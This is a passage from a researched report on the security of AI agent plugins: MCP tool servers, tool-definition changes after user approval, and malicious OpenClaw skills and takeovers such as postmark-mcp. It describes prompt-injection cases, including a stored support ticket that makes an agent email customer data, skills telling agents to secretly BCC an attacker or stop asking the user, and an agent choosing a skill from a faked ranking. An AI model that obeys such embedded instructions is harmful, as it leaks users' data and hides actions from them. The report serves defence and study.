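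Individual cases are clearer. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* concerns a server that Anthropic published as an example of how to connect an agent to an SQLite database. Its code inserted text from outside directly into database commands. Trend Micro, a security company, shows how an attacker could use this against a company whose agent handles support requests:

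1. The attacker submits a support ticket that contains a database command.
2. The flawed server runs the command, which stores a second ticket with instructions for the agent.
3. The agent reads the stored ticket as ordinary work and follows the instructions.
4. It emails a file of customer data to the attacker.

Anthropic had archived the server's repository on 29 May 2025, which means it stopped maintaining the code. Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June. Anthropic replied that the server was an archived demonstration and the flaw was "out of scope", and nobody planned a patch.

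By then people had copied the repository more than 5,000 times. Each copy is a separate project, so its owner would have to notice the flaw and repair it. Trend Micro thinks many copies are probably in production use, but the count does not show this, because people also copy repositories to experiment, suggest a change or keep a backup. Many of the copies may never have run. Anthropic had also labelled the code as a reference not meant for production. The label is a fair defence of the decision not to support the code, but it doesn't help someone who received the code inside another product and never saw it.

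Archiving a repository doesn't withdraw its package, either. Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL databases, archived in the same month, had a flaw that let attackers escape its read-only mode. FAUN.dev's *MCP vulnerability case study*, a short summary of someone else's investigation, reports 21,000 npm installs and 1,000 Docker downloads of the unpatched package a week after its retirement. The npm figure probably doesn't represent 21,000 people, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly, but some users' configuration files still listed it. A user who starts a server through npx has no reason to visit the repository and see that it is archived.

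### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people run the email server. Its author bundles an exact version of every library into each release, so a launcher can't substitute a newer one. The encryption library's maintainers release a fix on day 0. The server's author adopts the fix, then takes another week to test and publish a new release.

Of the 1,000 users, 500 have a host that updates the server automatically, and they are running the new version within three days. Another 300 update by hand, and in each 30-day period half of those still on the old version do so. The last 200 have pinned version 1.0.0 and never update.

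The table uses the median adoption delays that Hasan and colleagues found, rounded to whole days. The other numbers are invented.

| Email server's author | New release | V(30) | V(90) | V(180) | V(365) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses version updates, adopts after 10 days | Day 17 | 42% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| Uses no bot, adopts after 111 days | Day 118 | 100% | 100% | 27% | 20% |
| Has abandoned the server | Never | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

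How quickly the author releases a fix matters a lot for the first few months but hardly at all after a year, when nearly all the copies still vulnerable are the 200 pinned ones. With the fast author, most of the copies that ever update have done so by day 20. A study of only the copies that update would therefore report a median delay of 20 days or less, even though one in five of all copies stays vulnerable permanently.

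If the author didn't pin the dependencies to exact versions, the fixed library could instead arrive by day 2 on a computer that rebuilt its environment as often as Corelight's workstation, or months later on one that kept its cache.

### Which versions people actually run

The studies of tool servers by Guo, Shi, He and their colleagues used marketplace listings, code repositories and vulnerability records, which do not show which versions people have installed or are running. Kapner and colleagues read configuration files without starting the servers. Corelight recorded running versions, but only on one workstation. These data are not enough to estimate V(t) or n for tool servers, so the evidence is still weakest for the last two rows of the stage table, installation and restart.

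Download counts are a poor substitute for counts of installed copies. They include downloads by automated systems and exclude runs from a cached copy, so a person who has run the same vulnerable copy daily for six months may appear as one download.

An internet scan can reach remote servers but not local ones, which Padilla (2026) left out of *Exposed by Design*. Padilla confirmed 464 remote servers on 21 July 2026 and could not find 193 of them three days later. Some may have been offline only briefly, but if many shut down, their flaws disappeared without a patch.

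The companies that make host applications could find out more easily. When a session starts, an MCP server sends the host its name and version number. With the user's permission, the host could report these to its maker, which could count them much as browser versions were counted from Google's logs. The counts would show how many people run an outdated MCP server for email, but not whether the libraries inside it are outdated.

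## What happens to a user's approval when a tool changes

When a host application asks whether an agent may use a tool, the user approves a definition that the tool's server supplied. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, this definition contains a name, usually a description in ordinary language, and an *input schema*, which lists the arguments the tool accepts and the values each may take. Two versions of the email server's main tool might look like this:

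| Part of the definition | Version 1.0.0 | Version 1.1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `send_email` | `send_email` |
| Description | Sends an email from the user's account | Sends an email from the user's account |
| Arguments | recipient, subject, body | recipient, subject, body, attachment path |

Suppose the user chose "always allow" for version 1.0.0. After the update, the agent can attach any file that the server can read. A host that stores approvals under the tool's name will apply the old approval to attachments, even though the user never considered them. If an incoming message contains hidden instructions to send a private document to a stranger, an agent that follows them can now send the document in one step.

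The specification allows a server's list of tools to change. A server that supports change notices should send one to each subscribed host when the list changes. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but it doesn't require the host to ask for approval again when a tool's definition changes.

Security researchers use the term *rug pull* for a tool that turns hostile after the user has approved it. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists it among 38 threats to MCP. According to the paper, rug pulls are possible because the protocol doesn't require any check of a server's identity or contents, so hosts have to trust an address or a file path. Honest updates can also make an approval outdated, as the attachment example shows, and they are probably far more common.

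### How often servers change

In August 2026, Kraishan examined all 21,643 servers in the official MCP Registry, which had 72,606 version records. Of these servers, 8,900 had published more than one version. Kraishan checked whether each new version changed the server's short description, the packages that contain its code, or the addresses of any remote services.

| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
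|---|---|---|
| Any change in what the server advertised | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | 3,612 | 40.6% |
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote service moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

Kraishan counts a change as silent if a server's identifiers stay the same while its description or destination changes. Most of these changes are less worrying than the word "silent" suggests. About 90% of the servers with a silent change had a rewritten description. These descriptions are catalogue blurbs of at most 100 characters, and even a corrected typo counts toward the 40.6%.

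The percentages also leave out the 12,743 servers with only one version. The 4,547 servers that changed make up 21% of the whole registry. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the same registry for 89 days and found similar stability. About 12% of entries changed in any way within 30 days, and 3.3% changed their description. Three-quarters of the servers that Bharti could observe more than once never changed, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes.

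Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that a user's review at installation typically describes a server that had already changed the same day. That seems too strong, because if the time is measured from a server's first version, the median mostly reflects publishers correcting new listings within hours, before many people could have installed them.

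The 370 host moves deserve more attention, because a different host may mean a different operator. Kraishan thinks most were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a host application can distinguish a migration from a takeover. A move in the registry doesn't necessarily redirect existing users, because anyone whose configuration contains the old address will presumably keep using it until they reinstall the server or their host application reads the registry again.

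None of the 72,606 records contains a tool definition, because the registry has no field for one. The census therefore can't show how often the definitions that users approve have changed. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from 9,273 versions of 515 servers published on npm. By the latest versions, publishers had modified 32.5% of the servers' original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. The main changes were rewritten descriptions and new tools, which again suggests ordinary development.

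Kraishan also found that servers with silent drift had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding from a code scanner, though many of the scanner's findings were false alarms. Kraishan suggests that the two are correlated because immature development practices cause both. The comparison doesn't adjust for age or code size, even though older servers and those with more code had more findings, and older servers have also had more time to change. Drift may help a reviewer choose which servers to inspect first, but it is weak evidence against any one server.

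### Updates that widen what an agent can do

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) measured changes in tool definitions. The researchers took the official reference servers and 15 of the most downloaded third-party servers on npm, and sampled up to 20 releases of each from January 2025 to September 2026. They installed each release with the dependencies available on its publication date and requested its list of tools. They obtained lists from 604 releases of 39 servers.

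Tools' input schemas changed 1,197 times between consecutive releases. Of these changes, 580 were *backward compatible*, meaning that every call valid under the old schema was still valid under the new one. Of those 580, 412 widened what the agent could pass to the tool, even though developers usually regard backward-compatible changes as safe because nothing breaks.

Desktop Commander, for example, is a server that lets an agent run commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit, and rejected any other argument. Version 0.1.35 added an optional argument, `shell`, which names the program that interprets the command and could be any text. A user might have a rule, written with one shell in mind, that allows only certain commands. Once the agent can choose the shell, that rule no longer determines what will run.

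How much this matters depends on what the user had allowed. A user who let the agent run any command had already allowed it to start another shell, so the new argument added little. The change matters most to careful users, whose restrictions may stop working without notice.

Many of the 412 changes are less serious, because the count includes arguments such as page limits. The researchers looked for arguments that carry *authority*, meaning they determine what the tool acts on, where data goes or how something runs. Two of them labelled 176 arguments separately, and a third settled the disagreements. They concluded that at least 76 of the compatible changes added or widened such an argument. One change let the agent give Firecrawl, a web-scraping server, an address for a webhook (an automatic message to another service). Another let the agent name a different target project in GitLab.

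An automatic labeller flagged 84 such changes, all in six third-party servers, with 62 in just two of them. The researchers confirmed 66 of the 84. The study shows that some popular servers widen an agent's authority in compatible updates, but its sample is too small and selective to estimate how often tool servers in general do so.

### When to ask again

A host could ask the user again after any change to a definition, after incompatible changes only, or only when the agent gains authority. To compare the last two rules, let A be the set of calls that the old schema accepts, and B the set that the new one accepts:

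- The change is compatible if A ⊆ B, since every old call still works.
- The agent gains no new calls if B ⊆ A, since everything it can now pass was already possible.

The two tests can give opposite results. Adding an optional attachment argument passes the compatibility test but lets the agent make new calls. Making the subject line compulsory fails that test because it breaks some old calls, but it doesn't allow any new ones.

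Ameur and colleagues propose a rule, SchemaCaps, that refines the second test. It compares the possible values of each argument, including the default that applies when the agent leaves the argument out. Unless the host has a trusted list of harmless arguments, the rule treats every argument as carrying authority, so a publisher can't avoid a prompt by choosing a harmless-sounding name. If the comparison is too complex to resolve, the host asks the user.

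The researchers counted how many requests each rule would have produced for tools that existed both before and after an update:

| The host asks again when | Requests | What the user isn't asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Any part of the definition changes | 2,004 | Changed behaviour behind an identical definition |
| The schema changes incompatibly | 617 | All 412 compatible widenings; rewritten descriptions; changed behaviour behind an identical or compatible schema |
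| The agent may gain authority | 645 | Rewritten descriptions; changed behaviour behind an identical or narrower schema |

Every rule would also have asked about 907 newly added tools.

The compatibility rule is a poor fit for security because it produces almost as many requests as SchemaCaps, but for the wrong changes. The researchers counted 333 changes that only narrowed what the agent could pass. A host following this rule would interrupt the user for those but silently accept the new `shell` argument.

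Choosing between the other two is harder. SchemaCaps would have produced 1,359 fewer requests than asking about any change, but 807 of the avoided requests were for changes to only a tool's description or title. A hostile publisher could therefore put instructions for the model into a description without triggering a request. SchemaCaps would have produced 645 requests, compared with 1,197 under a rule that asks about any change to the schema and ignores descriptions. A host that adopts SchemaCaps would need another defence against malicious descriptions, such as scanning each new one for instructions and showing the user only the suspicious ones.

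### Changed behaviour behind an identical definition

None of these rules detects a change made only to the code. An email server can keep the same name, description and arguments while its code starts sending a copy of every message to the publisher, as happened with postmark-mcp in 2025. In Ameur and colleagues' staged tests, changing a tool's behaviour without changing its schema succeeded under every rule they tried.

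This limits how well re-approval protects against rug pulls. The schema controls what the agent may pass to the server, but a local server's code already has the user's access to files and the network. A hostile publisher therefore doesn't need to widen the schema, and doing so could trigger re-approval. The rules help more when the publisher is honest and the danger comes from someone else, such as an email sender who tricks the agent into misusing a new argument.

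A tool's behaviour can also change in an ordinary release while its definition stays the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, tested two versions of DBHub, a database server. In version 0.22.2, one call changed the database even in read-only mode. Version 0.22.6 rejected the same call, though the relevant definition was identical. This change was a fix, but a user who went back to the older version would lose the protection, again with no change in the definition.

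Even approval of a single call can become outdated before the call runs. Kim and Kang built a test tool with an optional recipient and connected it to OpenAI's Codex. The model left the recipient out, so the call would have gone to a safe default. While the call was waiting for permission, the researchers changed the default. All 12 calls held this way went to the new recipient, although the server had announced that its tools had changed.

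Kim and Kang tie each call to the version of the tool whose definition the model was given. A newer version may run the call only if an analysis of its code before the call shows that the effect stays within what the user approved. They tested this on six pending calls to create a GitHub repository. Switching versions would have kept three of the repositories private and made the other three public. Their system completed the calls for the three private repositories and blocked the others, whereas strict pinning blocked all six.

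The weakness is the labour of writing and reviewing an analysis for each kind of tool, which Kim and Kang did for four. Three of the 32 releases they tried had been reorganised so much that the analysis no longer applied.

For a local server installed from a lock file, a host could tie the approval to the installed code and ask the user again when that code changes. This would detect every code change, but it wouldn't show whether the new code was harmful. It also can't work for a remote server, because the host never sees the server's code.

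### What host applications do

Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products on 30 September 2026. They connected the ones they could run to a test server that changed its `read_file` tool during a session. The change removed a restriction on which files the agent could read and added a webhook address, but kept the tool's name and description.

| Product | Evidence | Result when a schema widens |
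|---|---|---|
| MCP development kits for TypeScript and Python | Test and source code | Accept the wider call without comparing definitions |
| Vercel AI SDK | Test and source code | Same by default; an optional check reports any change |
| VS Code | Source code | Keeps the approval, which it ties to the tool's name |
| Claude Code | Documentation | Matches permission rules to tool names |
| Claude Desktop and Cursor | Documentation | Unclear |
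| mcp-scan, a security scanner | Test and source code | No warning, because it compared only descriptions |

None of the six products whose behaviour the researchers could determine asks for approval again after a tool changes. This evidence is limited because the six include development kits, which are used to build hosts, and asking the user is arguably the finished host's job. Only two of the six, VS Code and Claude Code, are host applications, and the researchers didn't run either. For Claude Code they relied on documentation, which may differ from what the program does.

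Some hosts let users approve tools that don't exist yet. By default, GitLab asks users to approve every tool in each session, but one setting automatically approves "all current and future tools" from a server. GitLab advises using it only for servers the user completely trusts.

ChatGPT, which wasn't in the survey, instead stores a reviewed copy of a published plugin's tool definitions. In the OpenAI forum thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, the developer jbrodriguez reported that a new tool description wasn't appearing. A reply explained that changed names, descriptions or schemas need a new version, another scan and another review. A reviewer thus examines the change once for everybody, so users don't have to judge it themselves.

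This causes problems for honest developers. According to a reply to Shay-NoodleSeed in another forum thread, *MCP App updates / notification*, incompatible changes to a company's own app can cause errors until an administrator publishes the update, and ChatGPT doesn't notify administrators that an app needs review. The stored copy freezes only the definitions, and calls still go to the developer's live server, as a reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission* points out.

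Companies that build their own controls can choose the strictest rule. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for software that sits between agents and tool servers, detects rug pulls by hashing each tool's description and schema, though this too misses changes made only to the code.

### Browser permissions and repeated prompts

Browsers already apply a version of the widened-authority rule. If an update adds a permission to an extension, the browser disables the extension until the user accepts the new permission. Other updates install silently.

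Re-approval gives browser users more protection than it would give users of tool servers, unless hosts also confined the servers' code. The browser defines and enforces permissions, so an extension that lacks access to a website can't read its pages. A tool server's author defines its arguments, and the host can check only the values the agent passes.

Prompts also protect only the people who read them. Shen and colleagues list consent fatigue as a threat, and Ameur and colleagues warn that even 645 requests over 21 months would encourage people to approve without reading. Neither group tested this with users, and Ameur and colleagues didn't measure how many of the 645 requests users would have considered unnecessary.

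The number of approval requests would depend heavily on which servers a person used. For the official servers, SchemaCaps would have produced about one request per eight updates. For the popular third-party servers, it would have produced 2.7 per update, compared with 8.3 under a rule requiring approval for any change. A host could combine the requests from one update into a single prompt and show only what changed, such as "this tool can now attach files from your computer". That would probably be easier to judge than the tool's full definition, most of which the user had already approved.

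Users can often reduce the number of prompts they see. For example, OpenAI lets ChatGPT users choose whether connected apps ask for approval every time, before making changes, or only before important changes. A host that asks too often may lead people to choose the most permissive setting, which would protect them less than a few well-chosen prompts.

A move to a different host is a good candidate for one of those prompts. Kraishan recommends asking for consent again whenever a remote server moves, and found only 441 moves in the registry's first eleven months. Users can also check a move more easily than a schema change, since the publisher can confirm whether the new address is theirs.

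## How malicious plugins are published and installed

Many attackers publish a plugin that is malicious from its first version, then try to get people or agents to install it. The best-documented cases are on ClawHub, the skill market for the OpenClaw agent, where attackers published large numbers of malicious skills in early 2026.

### From a new account to an installed skill

According to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish on ClawHub at that time. An attacker with a new account had to wait only once, because the same account could then publish hundreds of skills. Each skill also takes little work to make. It can consist of one SKILL.md file, and Antiy thinks a language model probably wrote the 500 to 700 lines of documentation that accompanied malicious skills.

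A malicious plugin needs a name or stated purpose that attracts users. Koi (2026), a security company that audited the skill market ClawHub, found 29 malicious skills named after the market's own command-line program. A few misspelled the name, such as "clawhubb" and "cllawhub", but most spelled it correctly and added random characters, as in "clawhub-6yr3b". Most of the other malicious skills Koi found offered something popular, including 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 28 automatic updaters. Cryptocurrency users are attractive targets because a thief who copies a wallet's key can take the money directly.

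Publishers also uploaded the same skill many times. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) lists 28 copies of one updater that a single account published under names such as "auto-updater-161ks". Multiple copies take up more of the search results than one, and some may remain when moderators remove others.

Other attackers copy a real skill and change it slightly. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a clone of a 484-line skill for making presentations. Three added lines told the agent to run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files to the attacker. *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) covers a campaign that offered "improved" versions of popular coding skills. Attackers use the same trick with tool servers. Xygeni (2026), a security vendor, lists `mcp-server-pg`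 and `anthropic-toolkit` among the package names that attackers used in July.

A new skill starts with no downloads, which puts it low in ClawHub's search results. *Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, shows how an attacker could inflate the download count. ClawHub limited repeated downloads from one user, but its developers had accidentally left open another function that raised the counter without any checks. Silverfort published a test skill for managing Outlook email and calendars and used this function to request more than 20,000 downloads. The skill rose to first place in its category. Over the next six days it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, each time sending Silverfort only the user's name and the computer's network name.

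The researchers then asked their own OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks. It picked the test skill, citing its high score, which depended partly on downloads. This was one trial, but it shows that an agent allowed to install skills can be misled by a false ranking without a person seeing it. OpenClaw's developers fixed the function within a day of Silverfort's report in March 2026. Another researcher, Jamieson O'Reilly, told The Stack that he had earlier used a similar weakness to raise a test skill's download count above 4,000. According to Li and colleagues, criminals on ClawHub also inflated their download counts.

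### Three ways to do the harm

Once someone has installed the skill, its own code can attack the computer. Koi found two skills that offered a working search of Polymarket, a betting site. One line, among hundreds of ordinary ones, fetched commands from the attacker's server and ran them whenever the user searched. This gave the attacker an open connection to the machine and let them run any command on it. A third skill, which posed as a weather tool, read the file where OpenClaw stores its API keys and sent the contents to an outside address.

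A skill can also do harm without any code, by giving the agent harmful instructions. One email skill that Liu and colleagues found instructed the agent to add the attacker's address as a hidden recipient of messages, without asking or telling the user. Another banned the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions.

The largest ClawHub campaign instead persuaded people to install a separate helper program, which its skills claimed to need in a "Prerequisites" section. Windows users had to download a ZIP file and open it with a password. The password also kept scanners from inspecting the file's contents. Mac users had to paste a command into the terminal. The command installed Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

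Such a skill is hard to recognise as malware because the malware itself is stored outside it. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) examined one that posed as a Yahoo Finance tool. None of the dozens of antivirus engines that VirusTotal runs flagged the file.

The second and third methods overlap, because the agent reads the prerequisites too. Koi describes users who follow the steps themselves, while Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes similar text as instructions to the agent. Telling people never to paste unknown commands is therefore not enough, since an agent with terminal access may run them.

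### The ClawHub campaigns of early 2026

The first malicious skill that Antiy identified, a Polymarket trading bot, appeared on 27 January 2026. Mass uploads began on 31 January. OpenSourceMalware soon listed 386 malicious skills from seven accounts. One account, hightower6eu, had published 354 of them.

At about the same time, Koi checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. By 5 February, Antiy had counted 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts. Two of the accounts had published 1,067 of the packages, or 90%.

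The jump from 341 to 1,184 comes partly from new uploads and partly from a different method. Antiy searched ClawHub's historical repository, so its total includes packages that moderators had already removed. After the clean-up, the market had 3,498 skills by then. Most of the 1,184 were no longer among them, so the two figures don't show that a third of ClawHub was malicious. Koi's update on 16 February gives 824 malicious skills in a market of more than 10,700.

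ClawHub introduced automated scanning after these reports. Unit 42 looked at the market again between February and May and found five malicious skills that it had not blocked:

- Two posed as assistants for TradingView, a charting service, and used a fake prerequisite to install a program that steals data from Macs.
- One delivered Atomic Stealer from a README file padded with 22 MB of filler, which makes some scanners skip the file.
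- One, `money-radar`, gave financial advice through links that paid its publisher. It fetched the list of about 60 products from the publisher's website each time, so the publisher could change the recommendations after installation.
- One, `letssendit`, had agents pool cryptocurrency to launch a new token. The operator bought in first at the lowest price and could sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

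A search for password theft would not flag the last two, because the agent does what its instructions openly describe. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. The five are evidence of new methods, but they can't show how common malicious skills are because Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined.

### What 98,380 skills did when researchers tested them

Most counts of malicious skills rest on reading files. Liu and colleagues also ran the suspicious ones. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that index skills stored on GitHub, and narrowed them down in stages:

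1. A program searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as downloading code or collecting passwords. A language model also read the instructions for attempts to manipulate the agent. This left 4,287 candidates.
2. The researchers ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake keys and passwords, and recorded its commands and network connections for up to 60 seconds. 762 did something suspicious.
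3. Two researchers separately reviewed all 762, comparing what each skill did with its description. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection.

The sites' operators have since removed all 157. Many of the other 605 were legitimate tools, such as password managers and security testing programs, so a scanner's warning alone is weak evidence of malice.

The researchers then labelled each harmful technique. The table counts instances, and one skill can contribute several:

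| Technique | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading and running outside code | 159 | 25.2% |
| Steering the agent's decisions | 119 | 18.8% |
| Collecting keys and tokens from the program's environment | 112 | 17.7% |
| Sending data to an outside server | 86 | 13.6% |
| Overriding the agent's safety rules | 39 | 6.2% |
| Leaking the agent's conversation or other data | 35 | 5.5% |
| Reading files that hold passwords or login tokens | 17 | 2.7% |
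| Hiding instructions in comments or invisible characters | 16 | 2.5% |
| Disguising code | 15 | 2.4% |
| Searching the disk for keys and settings | 13 | 2.1% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 12 | 1.9% |
| Running arbitrary system commands | 5 | 0.8% |
| Requesting more permissions than the skill needs | 4 | 0.6% |
| Total | 632 | 100% |

Of the 632 instances, 532 were in SKILL.md files and fewer than a tenth were in scripts. Only 209 instances used the four techniques for manipulating the agent that Liu and colleagues class as attacks through instructions, so at least 323 of those in SKILL.md files used other techniques, such as a setup command that downloads a program.

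The table mostly describes one account, which was responsible for 85 of the 157 skills and 370 of the 632 instances. Each of its skills imitated a different brand and included the same promise, "Your credentials, your choice", along with a command that ran code from the attacker's server. If that account had used another template, the techniques could have ranked quite differently.

The total of 157 is a minimum. Liu and colleagues never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. They also rechecked 413 of the 4,130 candidates they hadn't confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. At that rate, the 4,130 candidates would include about 78 more malicious skills. Another 93.2% of the rechecked skills contained "dormant triggers" that the 60-second test didn't activate, but the researchers don't establish how many of these would have done harm. The corrected rate ranges from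 about 0.24% of all the skills if none would have to about 4.2% if all would have.

### Why the rates differ so much

*Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads*, from the antivirus company Bitdefender, gives the highest published rate, about 17%. Liu and colleagues found a rate roughly a hundred times lower. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of ClawHub, gives a rate between the two. The VS Code study by Edirimannage and colleagues offers a comparison with an older kind of plugin.

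| Source | Collection | Date | Counted as malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | ClawHub, total not given | First week of February 2026 | Number not given | About 17% |
| Koi | 2,857 ClawHub skills | About 1 February 2026 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi's update | More than 10,700 ClawHub skills | 16 February 2026 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 ClawHub skills | Early 2026 | 49 "likely malicious" | 1.9% |
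| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills indexed from GitHub | January 2026 | 157, confirmed by running them | 0.16% |
| Edirimannage and colleagues | 52,880 VS Code extensions | July to October 2023 | 26, flagged by at least four antivirus engines | 0.05% |

Most of the gap comes from mass uploads. Without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi's result would be 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. Without the largest publisher, Liu and colleagues' result would be 72 among 98,295, or 0.07%. A rate of 12% or 17% thus measures how many copies a few accounts uploaded before anyone removed them, and is weak evidence of how many skill authors are criminals.

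Timing probably explains why *ClawdPwned* found so few malicious skills. Its total of 2,556 skills is close to the number in Koi's audit that didn't belong to the campaign. It names several malicious skills from accounts that were active before the mass uploads, but none from hightower6eu. Its sample may date from just before hightower6eu's skills arrived or just after ClawHub deleted them.

Reported rates also depend on what counts as malicious. Edirimannage and colleagues flagged 5.6% of VS Code extensions as potentially harmful, but 88% of those merely contained packages with known vulnerabilities. Counting every extension with at least one antivirus warning as malicious gives a rate of 1.6%, while requiring four warnings gives 0.05%. The 0.05% rate isn't directly comparable with the rates for skills, because antivirus engines would miss many malicious skills that contain only text. Li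 and colleagues cite a figure of 26.1% for skills from another study, but it likewise counts vulnerabilities of any kind, so it isn't a malware rate.

The denominators are also problematic. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports that one ClawHub account published 955 skills in three months, and Tencent suspects that a template generated them. Thousands of skills like these, with few users, make the malicious share look smaller. Figures for package registries may count versions instead of packages. Xygeni, for example, reports a campaign of more than 65 malicious versions on npm, all of the same package. Repository counts can include many copies. In the case of the "improved" coding skills, 413 of the 487 repositories that carried the malware on 26 November were forks, or copies, of others.

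Most of the groups that counted malicious skills had products to sell. Koi and Bitdefender used their reports to promote free skill checkers, and Palo Alto Networks sells Koi's product. This commercial interest is a reason to distrust a rate given without a denominator, such as Bitdefender's, but not to doubt that the campaign happened. Koi, Bitdefender, OpenSourceMalware and Unit 42 all traced malicious skills to the same server address, and several of them named the same accounts.

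People don't choose skills at random, so neither 0.16% nor 17% is a user's risk of installing a bad one. Someone who installs a well-known skill from a link on its author's website faces a lower risk than the overall rate, while someone who searched ClawHub for a cryptocurrency tool on 1 February faced a much higher one.

### Why downloads are not victims

Download counts, which reports often use to convey the scale of an attack, can be far too high. Silverfort's test shows that an attacker can fake them, and on npm this doesn't require a software flaw. Tenable's *Download pumping* reports that a researcher with an office laptop added 17,000 downloads to a test package in about an hour by repeatedly requesting its file.

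Many package downloads are automatic. Tenable, a security company, found that each new version on npm receives 100 to 150 downloads from mirrors and security scanners. The attackers behind a malicious package called `ambar-src` exploited this by publishing 724 versions, most of them apparently harmless. The package passed 50,000 downloads in three days. At Tenable's rate, automated systems alone would produce more than 70,000 downloads, so the package may have had no human victims.

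Scanning may also account for many downloads of ClawHub skills. OpenSourceMalware reports almost 7,000 downloads for the account hightower6eu, or about 20 for each of its 354 skills. Researchers who audit a whole market have to download every skill in it, and several teams were doing so that week. Antiy found 60 skills from another account still online, with 14,285 downloads, or about 238 each. Scanning alone is a weaker explanation for these downloads, but ClawHub's counter could still be manipulated.

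A real download doesn't always lead to an infection. A skill with a fake prerequisite does no harm until a person or an agent follows its instructions, and a program written for Macs can't infect a Windows computer. One person may also install the same skill on several machines or try several copies. But download counters miss people who get a skill from a colleague or from a copy on GitHub.

The largest figures should be treated with the most caution. A campaign on skills.sh, another skill site, reached more than 1.7 million installs in July 2026 by using look-alike names for skills, some of which turned harmful later. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that Zenity, which discovered the campaign, stresses that the figure counts total downloads, not unique victims. Tencent attributes 247,693 installations and $2.3 million in stolen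 cryptocurrency to ClawHavoc, but gives no source for either number.

Browser stores can count users more accurately because they record how many people currently have an extension. In a study of the Chrome Web Store, Hsu and colleagues estimated that 280 million users had installed extensions containing malware over about three years, but that total presumably counts someone with two such extensions twice.

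The closest thing to a count of people affected by a malicious skill would be the attacker's server logs, which record the machines that contacted the server. Silverfort had such logs for its harmless test, in which it requested more than 20,000 downloads and recorded about 3,900 runs. The number of people was probably smaller, since one user can run a skill many times.

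## How trusted plugins are taken over, and what publisher checks prevent

A *takeover* gives an attacker control of a plugin that people already use and trust, so the attacker doesn't need a faked ranking or a persuasive description to attract users.

Attackers gain this control in several ways, and most checks on publishers address only one or two of them:

| Route | Cases | Check aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
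| The publisher turns hostile | postmark-mcp, the cloned Paperclip skills | Review of each update; identity checks expose only impostors |
| The publisher sells the plugin | The Great Suspender | Notice of a change of owner |
| A thief uses the publisher's account or token | Cyberhaven, debug and chalk, Shai-Hulud, axios | Two-factor login, trusted publishing |
| Someone reclaims an abandoned name | Skills in renamed GitHub accounts | Permanent retirement of old names |
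| An attacker gets into the build system | LiteLLM, TanStack | Separation of building from publishing |
| An attacker changes the store's own files | The Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace | A signature that the user's computer verifies |

### postmark-mcp

postmark-mcp was an npm package that let an agent send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Koi, which discovered the attack in September 2025, calls it the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Postmark maintained an official server of the same name on GitHub. A software engineer in Paris copied that code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp, using a real name and an account with a history of ordinary projects.

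Koi counts 15 clean versions. Version 1.0.16 then added one line that BCC'd every email to an address at giftshop.club, a domain that appears to belong to another of the developer's projects. The other recipients couldn't see the extra address, and the agent had no sign of the theft because the tool still sent each message and reported success. Any password resets, invoices or internal memos sent through the server were copied too.

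OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, independently reports the same version and method. The developer deleted the package from npm but did not reply when Koi asked for an explanation, so the motive is unknown. Publishing Postmark's code under Postmark's name suggests a plan from the start, but the package could also have been a careless copy that the developer later decided to exploit.

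The package had 1,643 downloads in total. Koi's estimates of the damage are much larger, and Koi describes them as guesses:

1. It starts with 1,500 downloads a week.
2. It assumes that 20% of these are in active use, and counts each as one organisation, which gives 300 organisations.
3. It supposes that each organisation sends 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day.

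Koi cites no data for the second and third steps and names no victim. The download figures also suggest a smaller number. The total of 1,643 downloads is barely more than one week's worth at Koi's rate, so the package can't have been in wide use for months, though Koi's account implies it was. At the rate of automated downloads that Tenable measured on npm, 16 versions would collect 1,600 to 2,400 downloads with no human users. Koi says developers were recommending the server to colleagues, so some people probably had email stolen, but possibly very few.

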